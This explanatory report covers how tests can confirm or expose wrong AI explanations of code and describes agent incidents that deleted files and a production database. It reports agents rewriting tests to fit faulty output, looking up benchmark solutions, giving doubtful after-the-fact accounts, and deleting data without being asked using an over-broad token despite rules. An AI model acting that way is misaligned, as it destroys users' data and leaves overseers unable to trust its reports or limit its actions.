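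Kang, Milliken and Yoo derived their score from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which here are the probability that a comment is accurate divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4.

Let p₁ be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the chance that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Each passing test multiplies the odds by p₁/p₂, and each failing test multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). After a number of passes and failures,

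new odds = old odds × (p₁/p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^failures.

Suppose that 80% of comments are accurate, and that a test passes 80% of the time when the comment is accurate and 60% of the time when it isn't. The odds that a comment is accurate start at 4 to 1. Each pass multiplies them by 1.33, and each failure halves them. After three passes and one failure, the odds are 4 × 1.33³ × 0.5, or about 4.7 to 1, which is a probability of 83%.

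| Passes | Failures | Odds | Probability that the comment is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.6 | 93% |
| 3 | 1 | 4.7 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 20% |

With these numbers, three passes and one failure make the comment slightly more likely to be accurate than it was before the tests. One test in five fails even when the comment is right, so a single failure is weak evidence that the comment is wrong.

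To compare comments, only the order of their odds matters, and taking logarithms keeps that order. The formula becomes

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + passes × log(p₁/p₂) + failures × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)).

The old odds are the same for every comment, so they can be dropped. Dividing the rest by log(p₁/p₂), which is positive because accurate comments pass more tests, gives a simple score:

score = passes − w × failures, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂).

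In the example, w is log(2)/log(1.33), or about 2.4, so one failure cancels out 2.4 passes. The formula for w printed in the paper has this fraction upside down, which would give about 0.4 and doesn't follow from the steps before it. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because the researchers never calculated w from p₁ and p₂. They set it to 100 in their main experiments and then tried values from 0.01 to 100.

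The score worked best when w was above 10, which gives failures much more weight than they had in the example. The researchers think this is because one false statement makes a whole comment inaccurate. A comment with nine true claims and one false one will pass most of its tests, and the few failures are the only sign of the false claim. This is a good reason to judge each claim separately.

A failure should also count for more if the tests are better. Suppose that tests of accurate comments pass 99% of the time and tests of inaccurate comments pass 90% of the time. Then w is about 24, and three passes and one failure lower the probability that a comment is accurate from 80% to 35%.

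The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which isn't realistic when a model writes three tests for the same claim. If the model misunderstands the claim, all three will probably fail. In the row with one pass and three failures, the probability is 40% if the failures are independent. If they all come from one misunderstanding, they should count as one failure, and the probability should be about 73%. Three failures of the same test idea therefore lower the probability much less than failures of three different ones.

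### A second version of the code

When a test fails, the programmer needs to know whether the description or the test is wrong. CASCADE, a tool by Kiecker and colleagues, checks this by having a model write a new version of the function from its documentation alone. If the original function fails a test and the new version passes it, the test probably reflects the documentation correctly, so the tool reports a mismatch between the function and its documentation. If both versions fail, the test is probably wrong.

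In the `startsWithAny` example, the new version would ignore capitalization, as documented, and pass the test that the original fails. If the model had misread the documentation as requiring the text to begin with every item on the list, its test would fail on both versions. CASCADE also discards its findings about a function if the new version fails any test that the original passes, because the new version is then unreliable.

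The researchers tested this on 71 Java functions, using both the incorrect documentation and the developers' corrected version. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the tests.

| Method | Wrong descriptions found | False alarms | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report any failing test | 41 of 71 | 27 | 60% |
| Use the second version as well | 15 of 71 | 2 | 88% |

The second version removes nearly all the false alarms but also most of the correct reports. Many errors go unreported because the tests don't compile or none of them uses an input that would reveal the error. The share of reports that were right also depends on how many descriptions were wrong. It was 88% when half of them were wrong, but 39% when only one in ten was.

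The simpler method may be better for someone checking an explanation they are about to rely on, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading to rule out, while a missed error could do much more harm. A team that scans thousands of functions overnight will probably prefer a method that raises fewer alarms.

Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE on real projects in three programming languages and reported 13 new mismatches to the maintainers, who have fixed ten. Sometimes the code was wrong. Bogus, a tool for making up data, was documented as generating random numbers across a very wide range, but it crashed near the top of that range. In RustQuant, a financial library, the documentation for a function that sets a value left out that the function returns the difference between the new value and the old one. The tests checked for the new value and failed, which exposed the omission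 even though they were designed to catch false statements.

### Explanations of bugs and fixes

Coding agents often explain a bug after trying to fix it. *ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such explanations can be trusted. In this benchmark, a language model uses an agent's explanation to answer questions about what the faulty code was supposed to do and what the agent's patch (its change to the code) does. The principle is that a good explanation should lead to correct answers.

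The explanations often described incorrect patches as correct. The benchmark ranked the agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, so the agents that fix the most bugs don't necessarily describe their fixes best. The researchers then built a separate agent that checks an explanation by running more tests, then rewrites it to fit the results. It improved the explanations of every agent they evaluated.

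It seems sensible to check the claim "this fixes the bug" like any other. The programmer can ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and a few more with inputs the agent hadn't tried.

*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) goes further and makes the explanation itself something a computer can run. It explains a bug with three kinds of condition. An input condition describes which inputs trigger the bug, an infection condition describes what is wrong inside the program while it runs, and an output condition describes the visible result. Here is how this might look for the shop's phone orders.

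| Condition | Why a member pays for shipping |
|---|---|
| Input | A member orders by phone, and the total is 50 dollars or less |
| Infection | Inside `shipping_fee`, `member` is false although the customer is a member |
| Output | The fee is 5 dollars |

The input and output conditions together form a property-based test. The system generates many inputs that meet the input condition and checks that all of them lead to the stated output. If some don't, the input condition is too broad and the model has to narrow it. The infection condition has to be true whenever the bug occurs and false in tests unrelated to it. "The customer ordered by phone" is true of every wrongly charged member, but it fails the second requirement because it is also true of non-members, whom the shop charges correctly.

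The researchers ran the system with GPT-5 mini on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It produced a test for 433 of the bugs, and 73.4% of these tests had both the right input and the right output condition. Only 51.6% of the model's first attempts were right. Most of the improvement came from running the tests and showing the model what had gone wrong, which fixed 83 wrong tests and broke only two correct ones. The system also dropped 44 tests that it couldn't get to work, and 35 of those were wrong.

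These tests can also check an agent's patch. They rejected 105 of 245 wrong patches from another agent, but also 19 of 151 correct ones. Tests written by OpenHands, the best alternative in the study, rejected 47 of the wrong patches. Many wrong patches passed because the test checked only that an error message had disappeared, and a patch can remove the message and still produce the wrong result.

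An explanation that passes all these checks can still point to the wrong place. One Django bug report concerned a function called `urlize`, but Django has two functions with that name, in different files, and one only calls the other. AutoCodeSherpa's explanation focused on the caller. The bug did show up there, but the faulty code was in the other file.

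## When does a passing test leave a wrong explanation standing?

A passing test supports an explanation only if the test would have failed had the explanation been wrong. Many tests don't meet this condition, including many that language models write. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had a model write tests for code with planted faults. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests treated the fault as correct behaviour, and fewer than 5% exposed it.

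### An input on which both accounts agree

Python's `round` function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 3.5 becomes 4 but 2.5 becomes 2. Suppose an assistant explains instead that it rounds halves up. A programmer tries 3.5, gets 4 and believes the explanation. Tests at 1.5 and 5.5 would also pass without revealing the mistake.

Coding agents often choose inputs like these when they check their own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines 249 runs in which agents wrote engineering simulations, checked them and still submitted wrong code. In 73.1% of these runs, the agent's tests left out relevant cases. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a simulation of vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the simulation failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can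 also have. These percentages are approximate because language models labeled the runs and disagreed on more than half of them before a final model settled the labels.

A test can also accept too wide a range of results. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

### A test written from the code

An assistant tells a programmer, wrongly, that 50-dollar orders ship free in the online shop. The programmer asks for a test. The agent opens `shipping_fee`, sees that the fee disappears only above 50 dollars, and writes this:

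```python
def test_fee_at_free_shipping_limit():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 5
```

The test passes because the agent copied the 5 from the code, so it would pass whether or not the explanation was right. A programmer who sees only the passing result may take it as confirmation. Anyone who reads the expected value will notice that it contradicts the explanation, so tests like this one are still useful if somebody compares them with the explanation line by line.

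To measure what happens when the code is wrong, Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code. One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error, which means the test will fail once somebody fixes the fault.

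Between 41% and 70% of the tests passed on both the faulty and the correct code. The set-up encouraged this by giving the model up to six turns to revise each test until it passed. Many test-writing tools also revise tests until they pass. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that passed on faulty code through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of them still passed with the fault present at the end. An agent that reads those tests to learn how the code works could explain the fault as intended behavior.

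A model's tests detect far fewer faults when it writes them with the faulty code in view. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five mostly small models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. When the model could see the code, telling it to reason step by step or verify its tests didn't eliminate the difference. Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, didn't reveal the problem, because it averaged at least 95% in both conditions.

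Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and test the usual version of a program instead of the one they were given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, changed a program that counts distinct words so that it ignored the last word. GPT-5.2 saw only the changed program, but its test expected a count of 10 for ten different words, and the program returned 9. Across eight models, about a fifth of the tests for programs altered in this way failed, and over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that models rely on patterns from training. The 99% figure is less striking than it sounds, because they had kept only programs for which the model's earlier tests all passed.

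Whether a model's tests capture actual or intended behaviour seems to depend mainly on what the model was given. In a pilot study reported in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) gave models only written business requirements, and the models' expected results agreed more with the requirements than with the real system. But in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even with written specifications and inputs that triggered the faults.

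### The same mistake in the explanation and the test

Now suppose the assistant says that the free-shipping limit applies after discounts, and writes its own test of that claim.

```python
def test_limit_applies_after_discount():
    # 60 dollars of goods with a 15-dollar discount
    assert shipping_fee(60 - 15) == 5
```

In this shop, the checkout calls `shipping_fee` before it takes off the discount, so the customer gets free shipping. The test passes anyway because it subtracts the discount before calling `shipping_fee`. The model's explanation and its test set-up both contain the same wrong assumption, that the discount comes off first. A test that placed a whole order through the checkout would have failed.

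If a model is wrong about a function's result, running the real code will usually expose the mistake. A test is more likely to miss the mistake when it is in the set-up, or when the agent can change the code or the test. In 28.5% of the failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues studied, the agent's code and tests shared an error. Kimi K3, for example, misread what a material parameter meant and used that misreading to calculate the expected results. Those agents had written the code themselves, so the figure for explanations of existing code is probably lower.

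In another 12.0% of the runs, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the wrong output. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own faulty program. An agent could do the same after explaining existing code, leaving the programmer with a passing test and a wrong explanation. Looking at the first version of the test as well as the last could reveal such a change.

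### A stand-in for the part in question

Programmers often replace part of a program with a stand-in, called a mock, while they test the rest. Mocking a card company's payment service, for example, keeps a test from charging a real card. But a mock can also replace the code that the explanation describes, and then the test can pass even if the explanation is wrong.

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
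import phone_orders

def test_member_ships_free_by_phone():
    with patch("phone_orders.shipping_fee", return_value=0):
        order = phone_orders.place_order(total=30, customer="a member")
    assert order.fee == 0
```

The `patch` line replaces `shipping_fee` with a stand-in that always returns 0, and the test then checks that the fee is 0. In the real shop, the phone system would still charge this member 5 dollars.

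Coding agents seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study didn't check whether each mock was a good idea, and agents may work on tasks that need more of them. To check an explanation, a reader needs to know whether the test actually ran the code it describes. Mocking only the payment service and running the shop's own code usually takes more set-up and makes the test slower.

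### Timing, intent and reasons

Some claims are hard to test because the result can change from run to run. An assistant might say that a customer who clicks the payment button twice pays only once, based on this code:

```python
def pay(order):
    if not order.paid:
        charge_card(order)
        order.paid = True
```

A test that calls `pay` twice in a row will pass, because the first call marks the order as paid before the second one starts. But if two requests arrive almost together, both can read the order as unpaid and charge the card.

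Repeating the test helps less than people might expect. If the two requests collide in 1% of runs, 100 runs will all pass about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Forcing the collision works better, for instance with a mock of `charge_card` that waits half a second while the second request arrives. But the programmer has to suspect the problem first, and such a test can take much longer to write than an ordinary one.

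Tests cannot settle a claim about intent or the reason for a design. If an AI explains that the shop deliberately charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50 dollars, a test will confirm the charge, but it would also pass if somebody had typed `>` instead of `>=` by accident.

### When the test is wrong

A test can also fail when the explanation is right. Suppose an explanation correctly says that a function sorts orders by total, and the test checks that two 30-dollar orders stay in their original sequence. If the function swaps them, the test fails even though the orders are still sorted by total. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes this kind of check as adding a requirement that nobody stated.

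Models often write tests with wrong expected results when they lack a full description of the task. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave a model short, realistic task descriptions and told it to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Its tests rejected 33% of the correct programs. When the model also received the detailed rules, its tests rejected none. In one task, a model without the rules expected a duration to read "1h 0m 0s" when the right answer was "1h". The researchers chose tasks with edge cases that are easy to guess wrong, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary code.

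To find out whether the test or the explanation is wrong, a programmer can first check whether the expected result follows from the wording of the explanation. If it doesn't, as with the two 30-dollar orders, the test needs fixing. Next, the programmer can check the input. A test might call `shipping_fee(30, member="no")` and expect a fee of 5, but Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the function returns 0. The explanation that non-members pay 5 dollars is still right. If the wording and the input are both fine, the programmer can follow the value through the code with a debugger. If a test sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the code, the result probably depends on timing or on something outside the program.

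Sometimes only a person can decide whether a change in behaviour is a bug. A system at Meta writes tests that pass on the old version of some code and fail on a proposed new version. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, sent 41 of these failures to engineers and asked whether the change in behaviour was intended. The engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Dismissing an intended change took only a few minutes. Even an intended change can matter to someone checking an explanation, because the explanation may describe the old version.

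### SWE Atlas Test Writing

The second part of SWE Atlas measures how well agents write tests for existing code. It has 90 tasks from 11 codebases, each with some important tests missing. One task asks for five tests of the export feature in paperless-ng, a program for archiving documents. One of them has to show that a repeated export skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp changes.

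Raghavendra and colleagues mark each attempt in three steps. First, an LLM judge checks that the agent's list of its new tests is accurate. Then the new tests run twice, once on the working code and once after the evaluators have removed the code in question. Every test must pass the first time and fail the second. Finally, the judge checks that the tests cover the cases required by a rubric. Agents rarely fail the first step and most often fail the last because they leave out a required case.

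The table shows the top six results in November 2026, next to the same agents' scores for explaining code.

| Agent | Test writing | Explaining code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 55.6% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 50.7% | 59.1% |
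| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 49.6% | 57.3% |

Each test-writing score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance. Refusals lowered Fable 5's scores. In July 2026, the researchers changed the tasks because some agents had started looking up the projects' real solutions, so older scores are harder to compare with newer ones.

GPT-6 Astra explains code about as well as Fable 5.1 but scores 16 points lower at writing tests. On engineering tasks where models wrote tests without running anything, however, Hamdi and colleagues found that 82.6% of Astra's tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 49.9% of Fable 5.1's. Neither model is clearly the better tester in general.

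In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test `handle_mail_rule`, a function in paperless-ngx that processes emails. It chose a case in which the program had already seen every email, so the function should have done nothing. The test checked that the function returned 0, made no further calls and left two messages in the mailbox. When the evaluators replaced the whole function with `return 0`, the test still passed. The reference tests used emails that the function should mark as read, move or delete, so those tests all fail if the function does nothing.

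*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that agents that write more tests also fail the removal step more often. The scoring explains some of this, because an attempt fails if even one test still passes. If each test independently has a 2% chance of still passing, an agent with five tests fails about 10% of the time and an agent with 20 fails about 33%.

### Working through a mutation check

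A programmer can do the same check by hand, with small mutations. Suppose the assistant says that the free-shipping limit applies after tax, and the checkout calculates the fee like this:

```python
def checkout_fee(goods, tax):
    total = goods + tax
    return shipping_fee(total)
```

The programmer tests an order with 60 dollars of goods and 5 dollars of tax, expects a fee of 0, and the test passes. The programmer then changes the second line to `total = goods` in a copy of the project, because the most useful mutation is one that makes the explanation false. The test still passes because 60 dollars is above the limit even without tax, so it was no evidence for the claim.

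An order with 48 dollars of goods and 4 dollars of tax is better, because only the tax takes it over the limit. The table shows the results of three tests under four mutations.

| Mutation | 60 + 5, expects 0 | 48 + 4, expects 0 | 40 + 4, expects 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = goods` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `checkout_fee` always returns 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| `shipping_fee` uses `>= 50` instead of `> 50` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
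| `total = tax + goods` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The 48-dollar test shows whether the limit includes tax, but it would also pass if shipping were always free. The 40-dollar test rules that out, so the two together support the explanation much better than either alone. Neither test detects the change to `>= 50`. That doesn't matter for this claim, but a claim about orders of exactly 50 dollars would need its own test.

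The last mutation changes nothing, because adding two numbers in a different order gives the same total. No test can catch it, and a programmer could waste time trying to write one. This problem grows with the size of the code. Charoosaei and colleagues tested a model on mutations that the projects' own tests had missed, and it failed to catch between 28% and 59% of them in up to eight attempts. Some of those were harmless, and others were hard to catch.

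Mutation testing is a stricter check than coverage. All three tests run every line of `checkout_fee`, so they have the same line coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also calls coverage a weak guide to whether tests find faults.

But mutation testing can't show that the code is right. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, point out that the method starts from tests that pass, which excludes any test that exposes a bug already in the code. This is a serious problem for checking claims about what the code is meant to do, though not for claims about what it does now. The SciPy test that expects the wrong error would do well in a mutation check, because it fails when somebody corrects the code.

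### What the other precautions cost

Before running a test, a programmer can write down what result to expect if the explanation is right and what result to expect if it is wrong. This takes almost no effort. If the two results are the same, the test isn't worth running. Having a written prediction also makes it harder to change the expected value afterwards without noticing. There seems to be no study of how much this helps.

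The results from Konstantinou and colleagues support writing the test before seeing the code. On the simpler tasks, the advantage remained even when they made the descriptions vaguer. The writer has to guess names and set-up, though, so some tests won't run at first. A person who has already read the function can no longer write the test this way, and an agent that has read it needs a new session.

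Having somebody else write the test takes a colleague's time or adds a second model's fees. Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the code, with Claude Fable 5.1, which could run the code but not read its source. The pair's estimated chance of producing three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent. The researchers didn't test either model alone, so some of the gain may come from using stronger models. The pair cost about 77 cents per attempt, while Claude Opus 5 working alone in the researchers' simple scaffold cost about 45 cents and scored 77.1%.

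If a claim only affects which file to open next, a prediction and one mutation are probably enough to check it. Before a change to how the shop charges its customers, more checking is worth a few extra cents or an hour of a colleague's time.

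## What happens when an agent acts on files it has misunderstood?

An agent that misunderstands files can delete data faster than anyone can stop it. In three well-documented cases from 2026, agents deleted about 48,000 project files, a 700 GB home directory and a company's live database. In each case, a simple check would probably have exposed the mistake before the deletion. Newer releases seem less prone to deleting or overwriting data without being asked, but nobody knows how often this happens in everyday use.

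### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project on the same Windows computer. The project analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) Russian-language news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

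The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that make one folder appear inside another. If the online shop has a mirror whose `images` folder is a junction to the real one, each file in it has two paths.

```text
C:\shop-mirror\images\logo.png    how the file appears in the mirror
C:\shop\images\logo.png           where the file really is
```

Deleting the first path deletes the shop's only copy of the logo. The agent's script did this on a large scale. It followed the junctions and deleted the files in the folders they pointed to, but left the junctions themselves in place. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

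The script also deleted files in `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's local history. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another computer, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the only first-hand account of these events is the developer's Reddit post, which no longer exists. Nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

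The agent wrongly assumed that everything under the mirror's folder belonged to the mirror. A few lines of Python can check that assumption without changing anything.

```python
from pathlib import Path

mirror = Path("C:/shop-mirror").resolve()
for path in mirror.rglob("*"):
    real = path.resolve()
    if not real.is_relative_to(mirror):
        print(path, "is really", real)
```

`resolve` follows any links and returns the real location. The program prints each item whose real location is outside the mirror. If it prints anything, a script that follows links isn't safe to use on that folder.

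A plain list of the files to delete might not have revealed the mistake, because every path on it would have started with the mirror's name. The number of files was a better clue, since the script was about to delete more than seven times as many as the mirror really held.

### A delete script tested on the home directory

Sebastien Guillemot wanted to stop coding agents from filling his disk with files in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files on Linux and similar systems. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) says he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` that would disappear later. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running, and Guillemot told it the script felt too complicated.

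Fable then started a critical review of its own design without Guillemot asking for one. During the review, a safety filter switched the session to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` could cause a cleanup script to delete files elsewhere. The agent had run into the same kind of problem in September.

To remove the danger, Opus 4.8 wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`. It tested the script by running it on Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's own files. The script should have blocked the deletion, but it deleted the files, and the only folder it failed to delete was `/tmp`.

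Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB and a week's work. It attributes the loss to a variable collision, which usually means two parts of a program use the same name for different values. Guillemot recovered much of the data because many files were on GitHub and Codex reconstructed others from fragments on the disk. Nobody else involved seems to have published a first-hand account.

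The explanation "This script can only delete files in `/tmp`" was wrong. The agent tested it on a folder outside `/tmp`, which was a good input by the standards of the earlier sections because a broken safeguard would behave differently there from a working one. But the test was harmless only if the explanation was true.

Running the script on a worthless folder outside `/tmp` would have tested the same claim at much less risk. Even that might not have been safe, because a script that uses the wrong variable can delete something other than the folder it was given. The safest place for such a test is a container or virtual machine with nothing valuable in it. Stepping through the script in a debugger, or having it print the folder it was about to delete, would probably also have revealed the problem.

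### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, also describes it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

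The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It encountered mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. It looked for a Railway API access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request for the volume, which contained the production data.

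When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", without checking whether several environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation.

This explanation may not be accurate, because the model wrote it afterwards and may have given a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about the details because the chatbot supplied some of them. The request itself isn't in doubt, since Railway also describes it.

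If the agent did guess, two lookups would have helped. Checking which environments and services used the volume would have shown that it wasn't just a staging disk. The agent could also have looked up what the request does. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes the company's documentation as warning that the request "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". The agent couldn't have learned from this warning whose data it was, but it would have learned that the deletion couldn't be undone.

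Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, but other customers can't count on the same recovery. The employee who answered the customer from 13 April said the deletion was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same help PocketOS got, and was told that these were "two very different scenarios" because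 PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

### False beliefs, permissions and instructions

The three cases had different combinations of causes, though newspaper headlines tend to describe them all as an AI gone rogue. A false belief here means a wrong assumption that is evident from the agent's commands or messages.

| Case | False belief | Excessive permissions | Ignored instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
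| Windows junctions, September | Everything under the mirror's folder belonged to the mirror | The cleanup script could delete files in the live project | Possibly, but only because of the false belief |
| Home directory, August | The new script could delete only inside `/tmp` | The test could delete all of the user's files | None known |
| PocketOS, April | The volume belonged only to staging | The token gave access to the whole Railway account | Yes, the agent had rules against guessing and destructive commands |

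The September entry depends on a second-hand report. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) says the developer had told the agent to change only the mirrored copy and leave the original alone. If so, the agent broke the instruction while apparently trying to follow it. If the copy had contained only its own files, deleting it would have been what the developer wanted.

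The PocketOS case is different because nobody had asked the agent to delete the volume. A better understanding of the files would have protected the production data, but even if the volume had belonged only to staging, the agent would still have been taking a destructive step on its own initiative.

The rule the agent quoted at length also didn't explicitly cover the deletion. It forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, and `volumeDelete` isn't a Git command. In its own message, the agent treated the rule as covering the deletion, and most people would agree, but a written rule works only if the model applies it at the right moment.

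Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to one environment or kind of action. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, disagrees and lists several narrower kinds of token, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its job of managing web addresses required.

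### When the command means something else

In some cases the agent may have understood the files well enough but not the command. In December 2025, Claude Code ran this on a user's Mac:

```text
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are project folders, and `~/` means the user's home directory. The command deletes every item listed without asking for confirmation. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* lists the losses, including years of project files and family photos. Willison (2025) quotes Claude later calling the command catastrophic, which shows that the model could recognise the error when it looked at the log. Putting `echo` in front of the command would have printed it, with `~/` replaced by the full path, instead of running it.

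Quotation marks cause similar trouble, especially when one command program starts another. In February 2026, a user asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders, and the script deleted the contents of a whole drive. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI-generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) traces the deletion to a backslash that was meant to protect a quotation mark but didn't work as intended in that combination of programs. The CyberSec Guru describes a similar quoting error by Claude Fable 5 when it was supposed to clear a cache for a project that preserves inscriptions in Bengaluru.

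An agent can also confuse a temporary folder with a real one. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. Most often, the model had tried to set `$HOME`, which holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This could happen if the change applied in one command session and the cleanup ran in another, where `$HOME` still had its old value. Printing the value just before deleting would reveal the mismatch.

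The cause of data loss isn't always clear. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking GPT-5.4 to move some source code from one drive to another and losing about 240 GB. The user had earlier redirected Windows folders such as Downloads to the second drive, which resembles the junction case. But the post doesn't identify the command that deleted the files, so the redirected folders may not have caused the loss.

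### What the makers' tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic test models for destructive actions before release and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI notes that simple requests like "clean the folder" can involve dangerous commands. It also found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during a task. An agent that finds unexpected changes may treat them as errors and undo them.

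OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% and then to 88% over successive models, so the failure rate fell from 34% to 12%.

The post adds that 12% is still too high to be reassuring. If an agent faced ten situations as risky as those in the test, with an independent 12% chance of failing each one, it would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of destroying something at least once. Most everyday tasks are presumably much less risky than the test, so this figure is a poor estimate of the risk in an ordinary day's work.

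Anthropic mostly compares releases in words.

| Release | What the maker reports |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Avoided destructive actions in 88% of tests, up from 76% and 66% for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reckless and destructive actions "substantially reduced" from Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, still with some reckless or destructive actions |
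| Claude Sonnet 5 | Less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 |

The trend is encouraging for both makers, but the table can't show whose models are safer, because the tests differ. Opus 4.8 was the model that deleted Guillemot's home directory. One incident is compatible with a lower average rate, but it shows that a better release can still cause a serious loss.

One test in Anthropic's notes on Opus 4.7 puts the model partway through a task, under time pressure, with no person to ask and a problem that is hard to solve without side effects. The model also does badly if it refuses too early or gives up without looking for a safe alternative. That is sensible, since an agent that never deleted anything would be useless for cleaning up. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 has fewer unnecessary refusals as well as fewer destructive actions, so the improvement doesn't seem to come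 from caution alone.

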